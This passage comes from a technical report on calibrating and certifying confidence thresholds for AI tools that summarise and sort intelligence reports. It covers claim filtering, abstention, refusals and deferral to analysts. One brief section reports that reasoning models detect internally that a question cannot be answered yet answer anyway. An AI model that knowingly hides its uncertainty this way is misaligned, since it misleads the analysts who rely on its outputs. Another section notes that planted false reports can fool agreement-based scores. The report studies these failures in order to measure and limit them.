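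Analysts could label linked claims as one unit, so that the tool keeps or removes the departure and return together. But longer units are more likely to contain an error, so the tool would probably remove more text. A simpler remedy is to show the removed claims in gray, marked as uncertain. Readers would then see that the vehicles may have returned, although the guarantee would cover only the text in black. Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest showing the separate claims beside the merged text, which would help readers notice anything the merging model added.

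### Guarantees for particular topics and answers

The 80% guarantee is an average over all summaries, so it may fail for some topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this problem in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

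Their first remedy replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt and answer, $\tau(x)$. It chooses the function that minimizes the average of

$$\ell(r_i - \tau(x_i)), \qquad \ell(u) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ -\alpha\, u & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

For an 80% target, the penalty is 0.8 for a threshold one point too low and 0.2 for a threshold one point too high. The best threshold therefore has about 80% of the $r_i$ at or below it. If the features record which groups an answer belongs to, the same share holds within each group. Groups may overlap, so a summary of Arabic reports about a cyber incident can count towards both the Arabic and the cyber guarantee. The fit also includes the new answer, with trial values for its unknown $r$, so that the guarantee is valid for finite samples.

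On the biographies, this method met its target for both popular and obscure subjects. It kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. But the claim scores predicted truth so poorly that the main biography tests allowed up to three false claims per answer.

A strict target can remove most of the claims in an answer. On medical questions with a 90% target, the method kept an average of only 24% of claims when it scored them by agreement between repeated answers. Cherian and colleagues then trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the share to 39%.

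Their other remedy adjusts the target chance of correctness for each answer. The tool aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the chance that all the claims it kept are correct. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target preserved almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported chances ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the kept claims were all correct. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

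For the airfield summary, a 70% goal means keeping six of the eight claims. The six with the highest scores include the return of the air-defense vehicles, but also the wrong depot. The tool might display a 55% chance that the whole text is correct. That is more useful than a single claim with a 90% guarantee, provided the reader understands that the 55% applies to the whole text and that most of its claims are probably correct.

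### Making an answer vaguer

Removing the claim about depot A leaves the reader with no information about the convoy's origin. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead makes a doubtful claim less specific. If depots A and B are both in the northern valley, "the convoy came from a depot in the northern valley" covers nine of the ten sampled answers. This statement is also true, although the model's most common answer was wrong.

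The method samples many answers and groups those with the same meaning. A language model starts with the largest group and adds the groups closest in meaning until the included groups contain a chosen share of the samples. It then writes a statement that fits the included answers and excludes the others. The team calibrates this share with the same kind of test that Quach and colleagues use. A higher share gives a vaguer statement that is more likely to be true.

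Jiang and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, 100 times per question on two sets of factual questions. Accuracy on the test questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, a set designed to be hard for GPT-4, the error limits ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest limit allowed more than half the answers to be wrong. When asked directly to be less specific, the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" and missed the intended accuracy.

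They also report that their small model had higher accuracy on SimpleQA than the much larger GPT-4o. The comparison favors the small model, because its answers were vaguer and the researchers had changed the grading instructions not to penalize vagueness. In one example, a birth date of May 8, 1994 first becomes "in the year 1994", which is still useful. At a higher confidence level, it becomes a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate", which is useless to the reader.

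The researchers also trained a model on these rewrites and applied it to biographies. It made the claims in the biographies more accurate, but the thresholds came from the question sets, so the formal guarantee doesn't extend to the biographies. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded two of the three researchers.

For intelligence summaries, this approach seems more promising than removal for places, dates and quantities, which can naturally be given at different levels of detail. A planner may need to know only that there are "between 10 and 20 trucks." The approach is less suitable for claims such as whether the air-defense vehicles returned, because there are few useful answers between yes and no.

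### Who decides what is true

All these guarantees refer to labels, which automatic judges often supply. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, was at least 0.35. The sentences "the convoy left depot A at 0600" and "the convoy left depot B at 0600" score 0.86 when compared. ROUGE-L works for filtering out irrelevant text but can miss an error that matters to an analyst, such as the wrong depot.

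If an automatic judge accepts wrong answers, the tool's true accuracy can fall below the guaranteed level. Suppose the airfield tool meets its 80% target according to the judge, but one in ten of the summaries that the judge accepts contains an error. If the judge never rejects a correct summary, only 72% of all the summaries are correct. Rejecting correct answers does less harm. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds with a judge that sometimes rejects acceptable answers but never accepts a bad one, although the sets become larger than necessary.

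Human labels avoid much of this problem, but they are scarce. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 labeled answers per dataset, while Cherian and colleagues had thousands because language models labeled them. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and then judged whether reference answers supported its claims. Language models had also written some of the reference answers, and physicians had written answers to only 201 questions.

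The medical labels also record whether the reference answer supports a claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. A correct claim counts as unsupported if the reference omits it, and a false claim counts as supported if it repeats a mistake in the reference. The same problem affects tools that search documents and answer from what they find. Ashby and colleagues treat conformal methods for such tools as one of six groups in their review. Wang and colleagues included a test with retrieved articles in the prompt and report excellent calibration. But they again added the correct answer to the candidates, so the result is weak evidence that a working search tool would be well calibrated.

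A guarantee for a search-based answer has to cover both the search and the writing. If the search misses a necessary document for up to 5% of questions, and the model adds an unsupported claim to up to 10% of its answers, as many as 15% of answers could have at least one of these faults. Even if both steps worked perfectly, the guarantee would not cover errors in the documents themselves.

Deception makes agreement between samples an especially unreliable sign of accuracy. If an adversary plants a report that the air-defense vehicles have left for good, that report may be in the tool's input for every version of its summary. All ten versions could then repeat the false claim, giving it the highest possible score, and the threshold would remove lower-scoring accurate details before the planted one.

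## Setting the threshold for abstention

The tool can withhold a doubtful answer instead of shortening it or making it vaguer, which would still leave the reader with an answer that may be wrong. The sorter files every report whose confidence score reaches a chosen threshold and leaves the rest for an analyst. Setting the threshold too low lets errors through, while setting it too high leaves analysts with work that the tool would have done correctly. The published tests described here used photographs and questions on trivia, common sense, science and medicine, and none used defense material.

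### Answer rate and selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) splits a tool into a part that produces an answer and a part that decides whether to show it. With a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, the tool answers when $s \ge \theta$ and otherwise abstains. The threshold determines the answer rate and the selective risk.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against answer rate (the "coverage" in its name) for every threshold. The table gives six points on the curve for the 500 reports in the sorter's threshold set, using rescaled scores.

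| Threshold | Reports filed | Answer rate | Wrong | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.97 | 200 | 40% | 3 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 60% | 6 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 350 | 70% | 18 | 5.1% |
| 0.55 | 400 | 80% | 38 | 9.5% |
| None | 500 | 100% | 100 | 20.0% |

The curve is nearly flat up to an answer rate of 60% and then rises steeply. The 50 reports that score between 0.70 and 0.90 contain 12 errors, while the 300 reports that score above 0.90 contain 6.

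These curves also show which of two scores ranks answers better. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At an answer rate of 60%, the error rate was 10% when they selected answers by the network's highest softmax probability. It was more than 20% when they selected answers by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

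### What the area under the curve can hide

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all answer rates. A smaller area is better. The sorter's area is about 0.05. Even a perfect score, which would rank all 100 errors last, would have an area of about 0.02, because the tool still makes those errors at the highest answer rates. Some papers therefore report the *excess area*, which is a tool's area minus the area for a perfect score.

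Suppose a second score also has an area of about 0.05, but with 11 errors spread evenly over the 300 highest-ranked reports and the other 89 ranked last. At an answer rate of 80%, its selective risk is 2.8%, compared with 9.5% for the first score. At 60%, however, its risk is 3.7%, compared with 2.0% for the first. Its risk is at least 2.7% at any threshold that lets the tool file a substantial share of the reports.

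A headquarters with a 2% limit could file 60% of its reports with the first score and almost none with the second. With a 3% limit, the second score would be better, since the headquarters could file more than 80% of its reports with it and only about 63% with the first. The equal areas do not show this difference, so a team should compare scores at the limit it intends to use.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

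If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, showing it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{error}}$. Deferring it costs $C_{\text{review}}$, whatever the answer. Showing it is therefore at least as cheap when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

*Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied abstention in the 1950s, sets the confidence threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the burden of a review to the harm of an error. If an organization rates a review at 5 and a misfiled report at 50 on the same scale, the threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90.

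The results on the threshold set are consistent with the rule. At 0.90, the sorter defers 200 reports and misfiles 6, for a total cost of 1,300 (1,000 for the deferrals and 300 for the misfilings). Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.70 both cost 1,650. Deferring every report would cost 2,500, and filing every report would cost 5,000.

The rule works only with calibrated scores. The supply report from the earlier examples has a raw score of 91.5%, so the sorter would file it. At its rescaled score of 75%, filing has an expected loss of 12.5, which is higher than the loss from a review.

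A score threshold of 0.90 is much stricter than a 10% limit on selective risk, because the threshold applies to each answer, while the limit applies to the average over all accepted answers. In the table, the 10% limit would allow a threshold of 0.55. But 20 of the 50 lowest-scoring reports accepted at that threshold are wrong, so filing one of those 50 costs 20 on average, compared with 5 to review it.

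Geifman and El-Yaniv object that meaningful costs are hard to state in many applications, such as an autopilot deciding when to hand over to the driver. They prefer to set a limit on selective risk. Their objection is a serious one for intelligence work, where it may be impossible to agree on the cost of a misfiled cyber warning. Rough costs can still narrow the choice. If an error costs between 25 and 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold should be between 0.80 and 0.95. Chow's rule also assumes that analysts are always right and have time for every deferred report.

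### Certifying a threshold

At the 0.90 threshold, 6 of 300 filed reports are wrong, an observed selective risk of 2%. The true risk could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the highest risk that remains plausible. With $n$ answered cases, $k$ errors and an accepted chance $\delta$ of being misled, it is the value $b$ that solves

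$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

For $n = 300$, $k = 6$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is about 3.9%. If the true risk were that high, only one sample in 20 would contain six errors or fewer. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 3.9%, but it doesn't have the evidence to promise 2%.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. Certifying a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence then takes 299 answered cases, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The table gives the number of answered cases needed at the same confidence level.

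| Limit on selective risk | With no errors | With one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Only answered cases count toward the test, so at an answer rate of 60%, a team has to label about 500 reports to get 299 answered ones. If the sorter's true risk at this threshold is 2%, it will almost never pass a test for 1%, however many reports the analysts label. Labeling mistakes can also prevent certification, because they raise the measured risk.

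### Trying several thresholds

The 3.9% bound is valid if the team chose its threshold without looking at the labels in the threshold set, as it can with Chow's rule. A team that tries many thresholds on that set and keeps the best one may pick a threshold that did well by chance.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted 5% chance of a false certificate equally among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and the bound for 6 errors in 300 rises from 3.9% to 5.1%. None of the thresholds in the sorter's table would then meet a 5% limit on the error rate.

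Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their algorithm sorts the labeled cases by score and tests the middle threshold. If the bound is below the limit, the algorithm tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. With 500 cases the search takes nine steps, so each test gets 5%/9, or about 0.56%. The bound for 6 errors in 300 is again about 5.1%, but this method can search among hundreds of thresholds. The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every one after the first depends on labels already used. A cautious team may therefore prefer a list of thresholds written beforehand.

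The algorithm did well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of them. With roughly 5,000 labeled images and a confidence of 99.9%, the algorithm certified an error rate of 1%. The network then answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. This required ten times as many labels as the sorter's threshold set contains.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes *fixed-sequence testing*, which does not divide the 5%. The team lists its thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest. It then tests each in order at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A false certificate can occur only if the first too-risky threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

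The sorter's bounds are 4.7% at a threshold of 0.99, 3.8% at 0.97 and 3.9% at 0.90, so all three thresholds pass the 5% limit. At 0.70 the bound is 7.5%, and the procedure stops. The team can use the 0.90 threshold, which the Bonferroni correction would have ruled out.

The first threshold on the list matters, however. If only 50 reports reached it, the bound would be 5.8% even with no errors, and the team would certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that fewer than 25 images reached in their ImageNet test, which used 5,000 labeled images and a 15% limit.

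A team with enough labels can avoid the problem by choosing a threshold on one set of cases and testing only that threshold on another. The sorter's team could do this with the 500 test reports it has set aside.

### Errors per answer and errors per query

A guarantee may limit the share of answers that are wrong, or the share of all queries that receive a wrong answer. The two are related by

$$P(\text{answered and wrong}) = \text{answer rate} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

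At the 0.90 threshold, the sorter misfiles 2% of the reports it files but only 1.2% of those it receives. The gap between the two rates grows as the answer rate falls. A tool that answers a tenth of its queries and gets half of those answers wrong still meets a 5% error limit per query received.

The binary search and *Learn then Test* procedures above bound selective risk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds wrong answers as a share of all queries received. Its tool generates several answers to a question and uses the model to check which ones agree. It picks the answer with the most matches and abstains if there are too few. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 extra queries, so the paper also offers a version that uses fewer queries by comparing only one answer with the others.

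Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the required number of matches, counting a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. For the sorter's 500 reports and a 5% limit, this allows 24 wrong answers. The sorter reaches that number after filing about 365 reports, so its selective risk would be 6.6% despite the 5% guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. They give versions that hold with high probability for a single set, but those still count errors per query received.

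In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. It abstained less often than methods based on the answer's probability when answers were long, and about as often on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

Both limits are useful. An officer responsible for the whole archive may want to know that at most 100 of the day's 2,000 reports will end up in the wrong place. An analyst who opens a filed report needs a limit on the selective risk, which is the error rate among filed reports.

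*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the per-query limit and aims for a guarantee on the accuracy of the answers given. The method fixes the answer rate, then calculates this accuracy by multiplying the share of correct answers that pass the threshold by the model's overall accuracy and dividing by the answer rate. The sorter keeps 294 of its 400 correct answers at an answer rate of 60%, so the result is 0.735 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 98%, or 97.4% after small corrections.

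That implies at most 2.6% errors, well below the exact binomial bound of 3.9%. The formula gives a lower figure because it treats the observed accuracy of 80% as exact, when a sample of 500 leaves it uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so its guarantee is weaker than it looks. On average over six datasets, 25% of the answers that the method let through were wrong, even though this was the best result in the comparison. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which a commercial supplier may not provide.

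### Certified thresholds on language models

Tests of certified selective risk have used fairly small language models. Shen's study of stated confidence tried to certify thresholds for its 22 combinations of model and task, using the exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction and 200 labeled questions per combination.

With a 20% limit, only three combinations received a certificate. The largest Qwen model answered 99.8% of the science questions with an 8.1% error rate and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions with a 14.2% error rate. A smaller Qwen model answered 93.3% of the science questions with a 10.8% error rate. With a 10% limit, no combination received a certificate.

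One reason is the small number of labels. If a model answers all 200 questions, a 10% limit allows 12 errors when the team tests one threshold, but only 8 when it corrects for testing 20. The best model was wrong on about 8% of the science questions, or about 16 errors in 200. The other reason is that stated confidence ranked answers poorly, with a ranking ability between 0.47 and 0.66. One Gemma model answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its ranking ability was 0.51, so deferring its least confident answers would hardly have helped.

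A certificate also applies only to the task used to set its threshold. When Shen used thresholds set on the science questions for TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Better scores and more labels give better results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table gives some of their results with the exact binomial bound on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

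| Model | Errors without abstention | Answer rate, 10% limit | Answer rate, 5% limit | Splits with no certified threshold, 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 87% | 66% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 62% | 18% | 34 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 61% | 39% | 0 of 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 13% | 4% | 86 of 100 |

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the answer rate. Llama was wrong slightly more often than the small Qwen model, but it could answer twice as many questions under the 5% limit because fewer of its lowest-entropy answers were wrong.

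The program that produced these results is less strict than the theory in the same paper. The theory divides the chance of error among the thresholds, but the program tests every score in the calibration set at the full 5% level and keeps the loosest one that passes. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure and the program doesn't. The less strict testing may have affected Vicuna-13B's results. Its error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5% in the 14 splits that yielded a threshold under the 5% limit, and a threshold that passes only occasionally has probably passed by luck.

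In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues use the same bound and also skip the correction for testing several thresholds, reasoning that risk normally rises as the tool answers more questions. With a 15% error limit on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers. That was 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier technique that trains a model to predict which answers are correct. The limit was not demanding, since the model's error rate without abstention was about 16.5%.

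A looser bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality, can only make a tool answer fewer questions than the exact bound would. In one comparison, COIN appeared to keep more correct answers with Hoeffding's inequality because the scoring gives a split zero whenever its test error exceeds the limit, and a more cautious threshold exceeds the limit on fewer splits.

COIN was more conservative with fewer labels. On TriviaQA with a 15% error limit, the error rate among answered questions averaged 12.6% when half the data was used for calibration and 10.2% when only a tenth was. To keep the guarantee, a team with few labels therefore has to defer answers that it could safely have shown.

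### Wrong answers with zero entropy

Semantic entropy is zero, the best possible score, when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such answers in tests of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. A Qwen model had a large cluster of answers with entropy near zero, and no entropy threshold can separate the correct answers in that cluster from the wrong ones.

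This puts a lower limit on the selective risk, as with the second score in the sorter example. On biomedical questions, a Mistral model using entropy-based scores had an error rate of at least 15% unless it abstained on almost everything. When Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target.

The second signal comes from a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer will be correct. Neither signal was always better. On trivia, entropy scored 0.88 for ranking ability with Llama and the classifier scored 0.81, while with Qwen entropy scored 0.84 and the classifier 0.89. Combining the two generally improved both the risk-coverage curve and the match between target and actual error rates. The clearest exception was the hardest medical dataset, where the combination didn't reliably bring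 the error rate closer to its target.

The study measures that match with the *target calibration error*, the average gap between the error rate a team asks for and the one it gets, using targets from 5% to 30%. This figure is useful to request from a supplier, because a tool can rank its answers well overall and still have a high minimum error rate.

The classifier needs labeled answers and access to the model's internals, and the study covers only small models and short answers. But large models may well have the same weakness. In tests by Ou and colleagues, agreement scores ranked DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers only slightly better than chance.

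### Abstaining on the basis of prediction sets

A team that already produces prediction sets might use them for abstention, for instance by filing a report when its set contains one category and deferring it otherwise. Set coverage doesn't determine how many of the filed reports will be wrong. For example, two rules could each have 90% set coverage on 1,000 reports. One gives every report a single category and misfiles 100 of them. The other gives 900 reports the correct single category and defers the remaining 100 because their sets are empty, so it misfiles none.

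*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers and proposes a remedy. The team fixes its thresholds on one set of labeled cases, then counts single answers, deferrals and wrong single answers on a separate set. The exact binomial bound applies to each of these rates, but it would not apply to rates from the calibration cases, because those cases influenced the thresholds.

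*CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to decide when to abstain. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose a different error tolerance for each query. The program can then give a single answer, a set of answers or none. It maintained 90% set coverage, improved the detection of wrong answers by 22.2% in the best case and reduced calibration error by more than 70% compared with a fixed tolerance. The guarantee concerns set coverage, so a team that wants to limit errors among single answers would still have to certify that rate separately.

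### Models that abstain without a threshold

A language model can also say that it doesn't know, which would be valuable when the available material doesn't answer a question, such as when a convoy left if no report mentions the time. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Some had unknown answers, and others rested on false premises, left out necessary details or depended on outdated information.

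The models often answered anyway, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved, but fail to say so. If that is right, a classifier that reads the model's internal state could catch some of these cases.

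Both studies date from mid-2025, so the newer models on GenAI.mil may behave better. Until someone tests them, a team shouldn't count on them to abstain on their own.

A threshold can catch unanswerable queries only if they tend to get low scores. The calibration set should therefore include them in their natural proportion, with any definite answer to them labeled as wrong. Otherwise the certified error rate will apply only to queries that have an answer. The same goes for reports that fit none of the sorter's six categories.

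### Counting refusals separately

Commercial models also decline some queries on policy grounds, for example because a question mentions explosives. Researchers don't always distinguish these refusals from abstention, since Kirichenko and colleagues define abstaining as refusing to answer definitively. The distinction matters for a defense tool because legitimate military questions may resemble questions that a supplier's policy forbids.

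Suppose a question-answering tool receives 2,000 queries. It refuses 200, defers 600 because its confidence is low, and answers 1,200, of which 24 are wrong. Its selective risk is 24/1,200, or 2%. If an evaluator counts the refusals as wrong answers, the error rate becomes 224/1,400, or 16%; if the evaluator counts them as safe, correct responses, it becomes 24/1,400, or 1.7%. Neither figure measures how often the tool's answers are wrong.

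Counting refusals as deferrals leaves the selective risk at 2% but makes the tool appear unsure about 800 queries. A lower threshold would recover some of the 600 deferred answers but none of the 200 refused ones, which would require a different policy or model. Refusals also reduce the number of wrong answers per query received, so a tool could more easily meet a limit on that rate by refusing more questions.

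Refused queries have no answer to score, but if the team leaves them out of the calibration set, the certificate doesn't cover them. If the supplier later relaxes its policy, the tool will start answering kinds of queries that the team never tested. Malformed output should also be counted separately. In Shen's tests, the smallest Llama model gave a usable confidence score for only 71.6% of questions, and unreadable responses counted as deferrals. A better prompt might recover some of those answers without changing the threshold.

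## Sending deferred queries to analysts

At a threshold of 0.90, the sorter files 1,200 of the day's 2,000 reports and misfiles 2% of those. The other 800 go to analysts, who also make mistakes and have limited time. A headquarters therefore needs to know the combined error rate of the tool and the analysts. The experiments described here measured how people handle deferred cases and prediction sets, but nearly all the participants were members of the public, and none of the material came from defense.

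### Total error and analyst time

If a deferred report takes five minutes, 800 of them take about 67 hours, or nine analysts on eight-hour shifts. With an answer rate $a$, a selective risk $r$ and an analyst error rate $h$ on the deferred reports,

$$\text{total error} = a\,r + (1-a)\,h.$$

If analysts are wrong on 15% of the deferred reports, the total error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%, or 144 reports a day. The analysts make 120 of those mistakes and the tool makes 24, so improving the tool's 2% error rate would hardly change the total. If overload doubles the analysts' error rate to 30%, the total rises to 13.2%, or 264 reports a day.

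The table shows the formula's results at other thresholds, calculated with the selective risks from the sorter's threshold set and the same assumed analyst error rate throughout.

| Threshold | Deferred per day | Analysts needed | Total error, analysts wrong on 15% | Total error, analysts wrong on 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 800 | 9 | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 7 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
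| 0.55 | 400 | 5 | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Suppose the headquarters has only seven analysts, who can review 672 reports a day. A threshold of 0.90 overloads them, and the total error may reach 13.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 lets them keep up, and the total error is 8.1%. The lower threshold is better for the headquarters even though it raises the tool's selective risk from 2% to 5.1%. That would exceed a certified 5% limit, so a headquarters that wants to keep the limit has to find more analysts or let some reports wait.

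### A fixed number of reviews

When the number of analysts is fixed, the tool can defer as many reports as they can handle, starting with the lowest scores. The threshold then varies from day to day. On a day with 3,000 reports, 1,200 would normally score below 0.90, but nine analysts can review only 864. If the tool files the rest, its answer rate rises to 71% and its selective risk to more than 5%.

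This makes deferral a ranking problem, because a score that ranks reports better would put more of the errors among the 864 deferred reports. Reports arrive throughout the day, so the tool can't rank them all before acting on the first. It could use yesterday's cutoff and lower it when the queue grows.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, limited deferrals to about 1% of images from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where most images contain no animal. Within that limit, they deferred the range of model scores that gave the highest combined accuracy of human and model. They estimate that this cuts human review from 302 hours a month to at most 3. The saving is probably smaller, because the 302-hour figure is based on about ten seconds for every image, while they estimate that easy images take one second.

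### Why deferred cases are hard for people too

A low confidence score often means that a report is vague, incomplete or relevant to two categories. The analyst faces the same difficulty when reading it, so an analyst's accuracy on ordinary reports doesn't reliably predict their accuracy on deferred ones.

The Serengeti images that the model deferred were also hard for people. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers had labeled about 96% of all images correctly, but when Bondi and colleagues gave 198 people a sample of deferred images without the model's help, they were right on only 58.4%. The drop is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the sample so that the model was wrong on half of it. People also tended to fail on the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on about 66% of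 the images it classified correctly and 51% of those it got wrong.

The sorter's first choice is correct for 53% of the reports it defers. Analysts with a 15% error rate would do much better, but if they were wrong on nearly half of these reports, the 67 hours would be wasted. A team should therefore measure analyst error on deferred reports before deciding how many to defer.

### Learning to defer

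The cost rule in the previous section assumed that analysts are always right. With a review cost of 5, an error cost of 50 and an analyst error rate of 15%, deferring a report costs 5 + 0.15 × 50 = 12.5. Filing it costs the same when the tool's confidence is 0.75, so the threshold for filing falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

*Learning to defer* goes further and estimates the analyst's chance of being right on each report. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the rule that minimizes errors when reviews cost nothing:

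$$\text{defer if } P(\text{human correct} \mid x) > \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

The left side is the human's chance of being right on case $x$, and the right side is the probability of the most likely answer. Suppose the sorter is 60% confident about a technical log that analysts get right only 55% of the time. An ordinary threshold would defer the log, but this rule would file it. Now suppose the sorter is 92% confident about a report on a nearby unit that analysts know well, and they get such reports right 99% of the time. The rule would defer that report, even though it scores above 0.90. With the costs above, a review is justified only if the analysts' accuracy exceeds the sorter's confidence by more than 10 percentage points, so the sorter should file both.

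To learn the left side, a team needs analysts' own answers on a sample of all reports, including ones the tool would file. Records from daily work aren't enough because they cover only deferred reports. The correct categories must come from someone else, because an analyst whose answer serves as the label will always appear to be right. The sorter's team could have the analysts on duty categorize the 500 reports in the rescaling set while a separate panel settles the correct categories. At five minutes per report, that would take the analysts about 42 hours, plus the panel's time. Each of nine analysts would handle about 55 reports, so an individual error rate of 15% would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

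More data may not be enough for the system to choose well between the model and an analyst. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that makes this choice must be calibrated finely enough to find the cases where each is better. This gets harder as the human's expertise grows, and it becomes impossible if the human relies on information the system can't observe. For example, an analyst who has just spoken to a supply officer may know what a vague report means. The system can learn that analysts are right on, say, 80% of vague reports, but it can't identify which ones the analyst has heard about.

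For the sorter, it is probably better to start with a single threshold and measure analyst error in each large category. If analysts are worse than the tool at one type of report, the team can make an exception for that type without training another model.

### Whether to show the tool's guess

The wildlife experiment also tested what to tell people about a deferred image. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. Participants were most accurate with only the note, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% with no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. Averaged across the conditions with and without the note, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

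When participants saw only the prediction, they gained 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly and lost 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only where the model is right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. The sorter is right on only 53%, so its analysts would probably do better without the prediction.

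These results may not apply to a team of analysts. The participants did not know that the model had deferred every image, but analysts know that everything in their queue is there because the tool was unsure, so the note might soon stop making them more careful. Two experts on the Serengeti images also took the test, and both did better when told about the deferral. Their results differed in other ways, however, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the findings hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

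One cautious approach is to have analysts choose a category before they see the tool's suggestion. Seeing it afterwards can still help them correct a slip, but a wrong suggestion can't influence their first answers, which remain usable as labels.

### What prediction sets do for people

A prediction set might be a better aid than a single guess because it offers alternatives. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets in a randomized trial. Participants classified photographs, the sentiment of online comments, and names in sentences. They received no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three.

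People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top three answers in all three tasks. On the comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The differences were statistically significant but modest. The model alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on the comments (67.2%) and on the names task, so letting a person make the final choice lowered accuracy in those two tasks.

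The sets did not reliably save time. People were significantly faster with them only on the names task, and were fastest without help on the comments. A headquarters shouldn't assume that lists will reduce the five minutes per report. If reading a list added 30 seconds, 800 reports would take nearly seven more hours, or almost one more analyst shift.

Analysts also have less to gain from conformal sets on deferred cases. Cresswell and colleagues found that the sets helped most when they contained one answer, which usually happens when the model is confident. A selective tool would answer many of those cases itself. Some deferred reports still produce one-category sets. The supply report with 75% confidence has only supply in its set, so the set gives the analyst the same information as the tool's guess.

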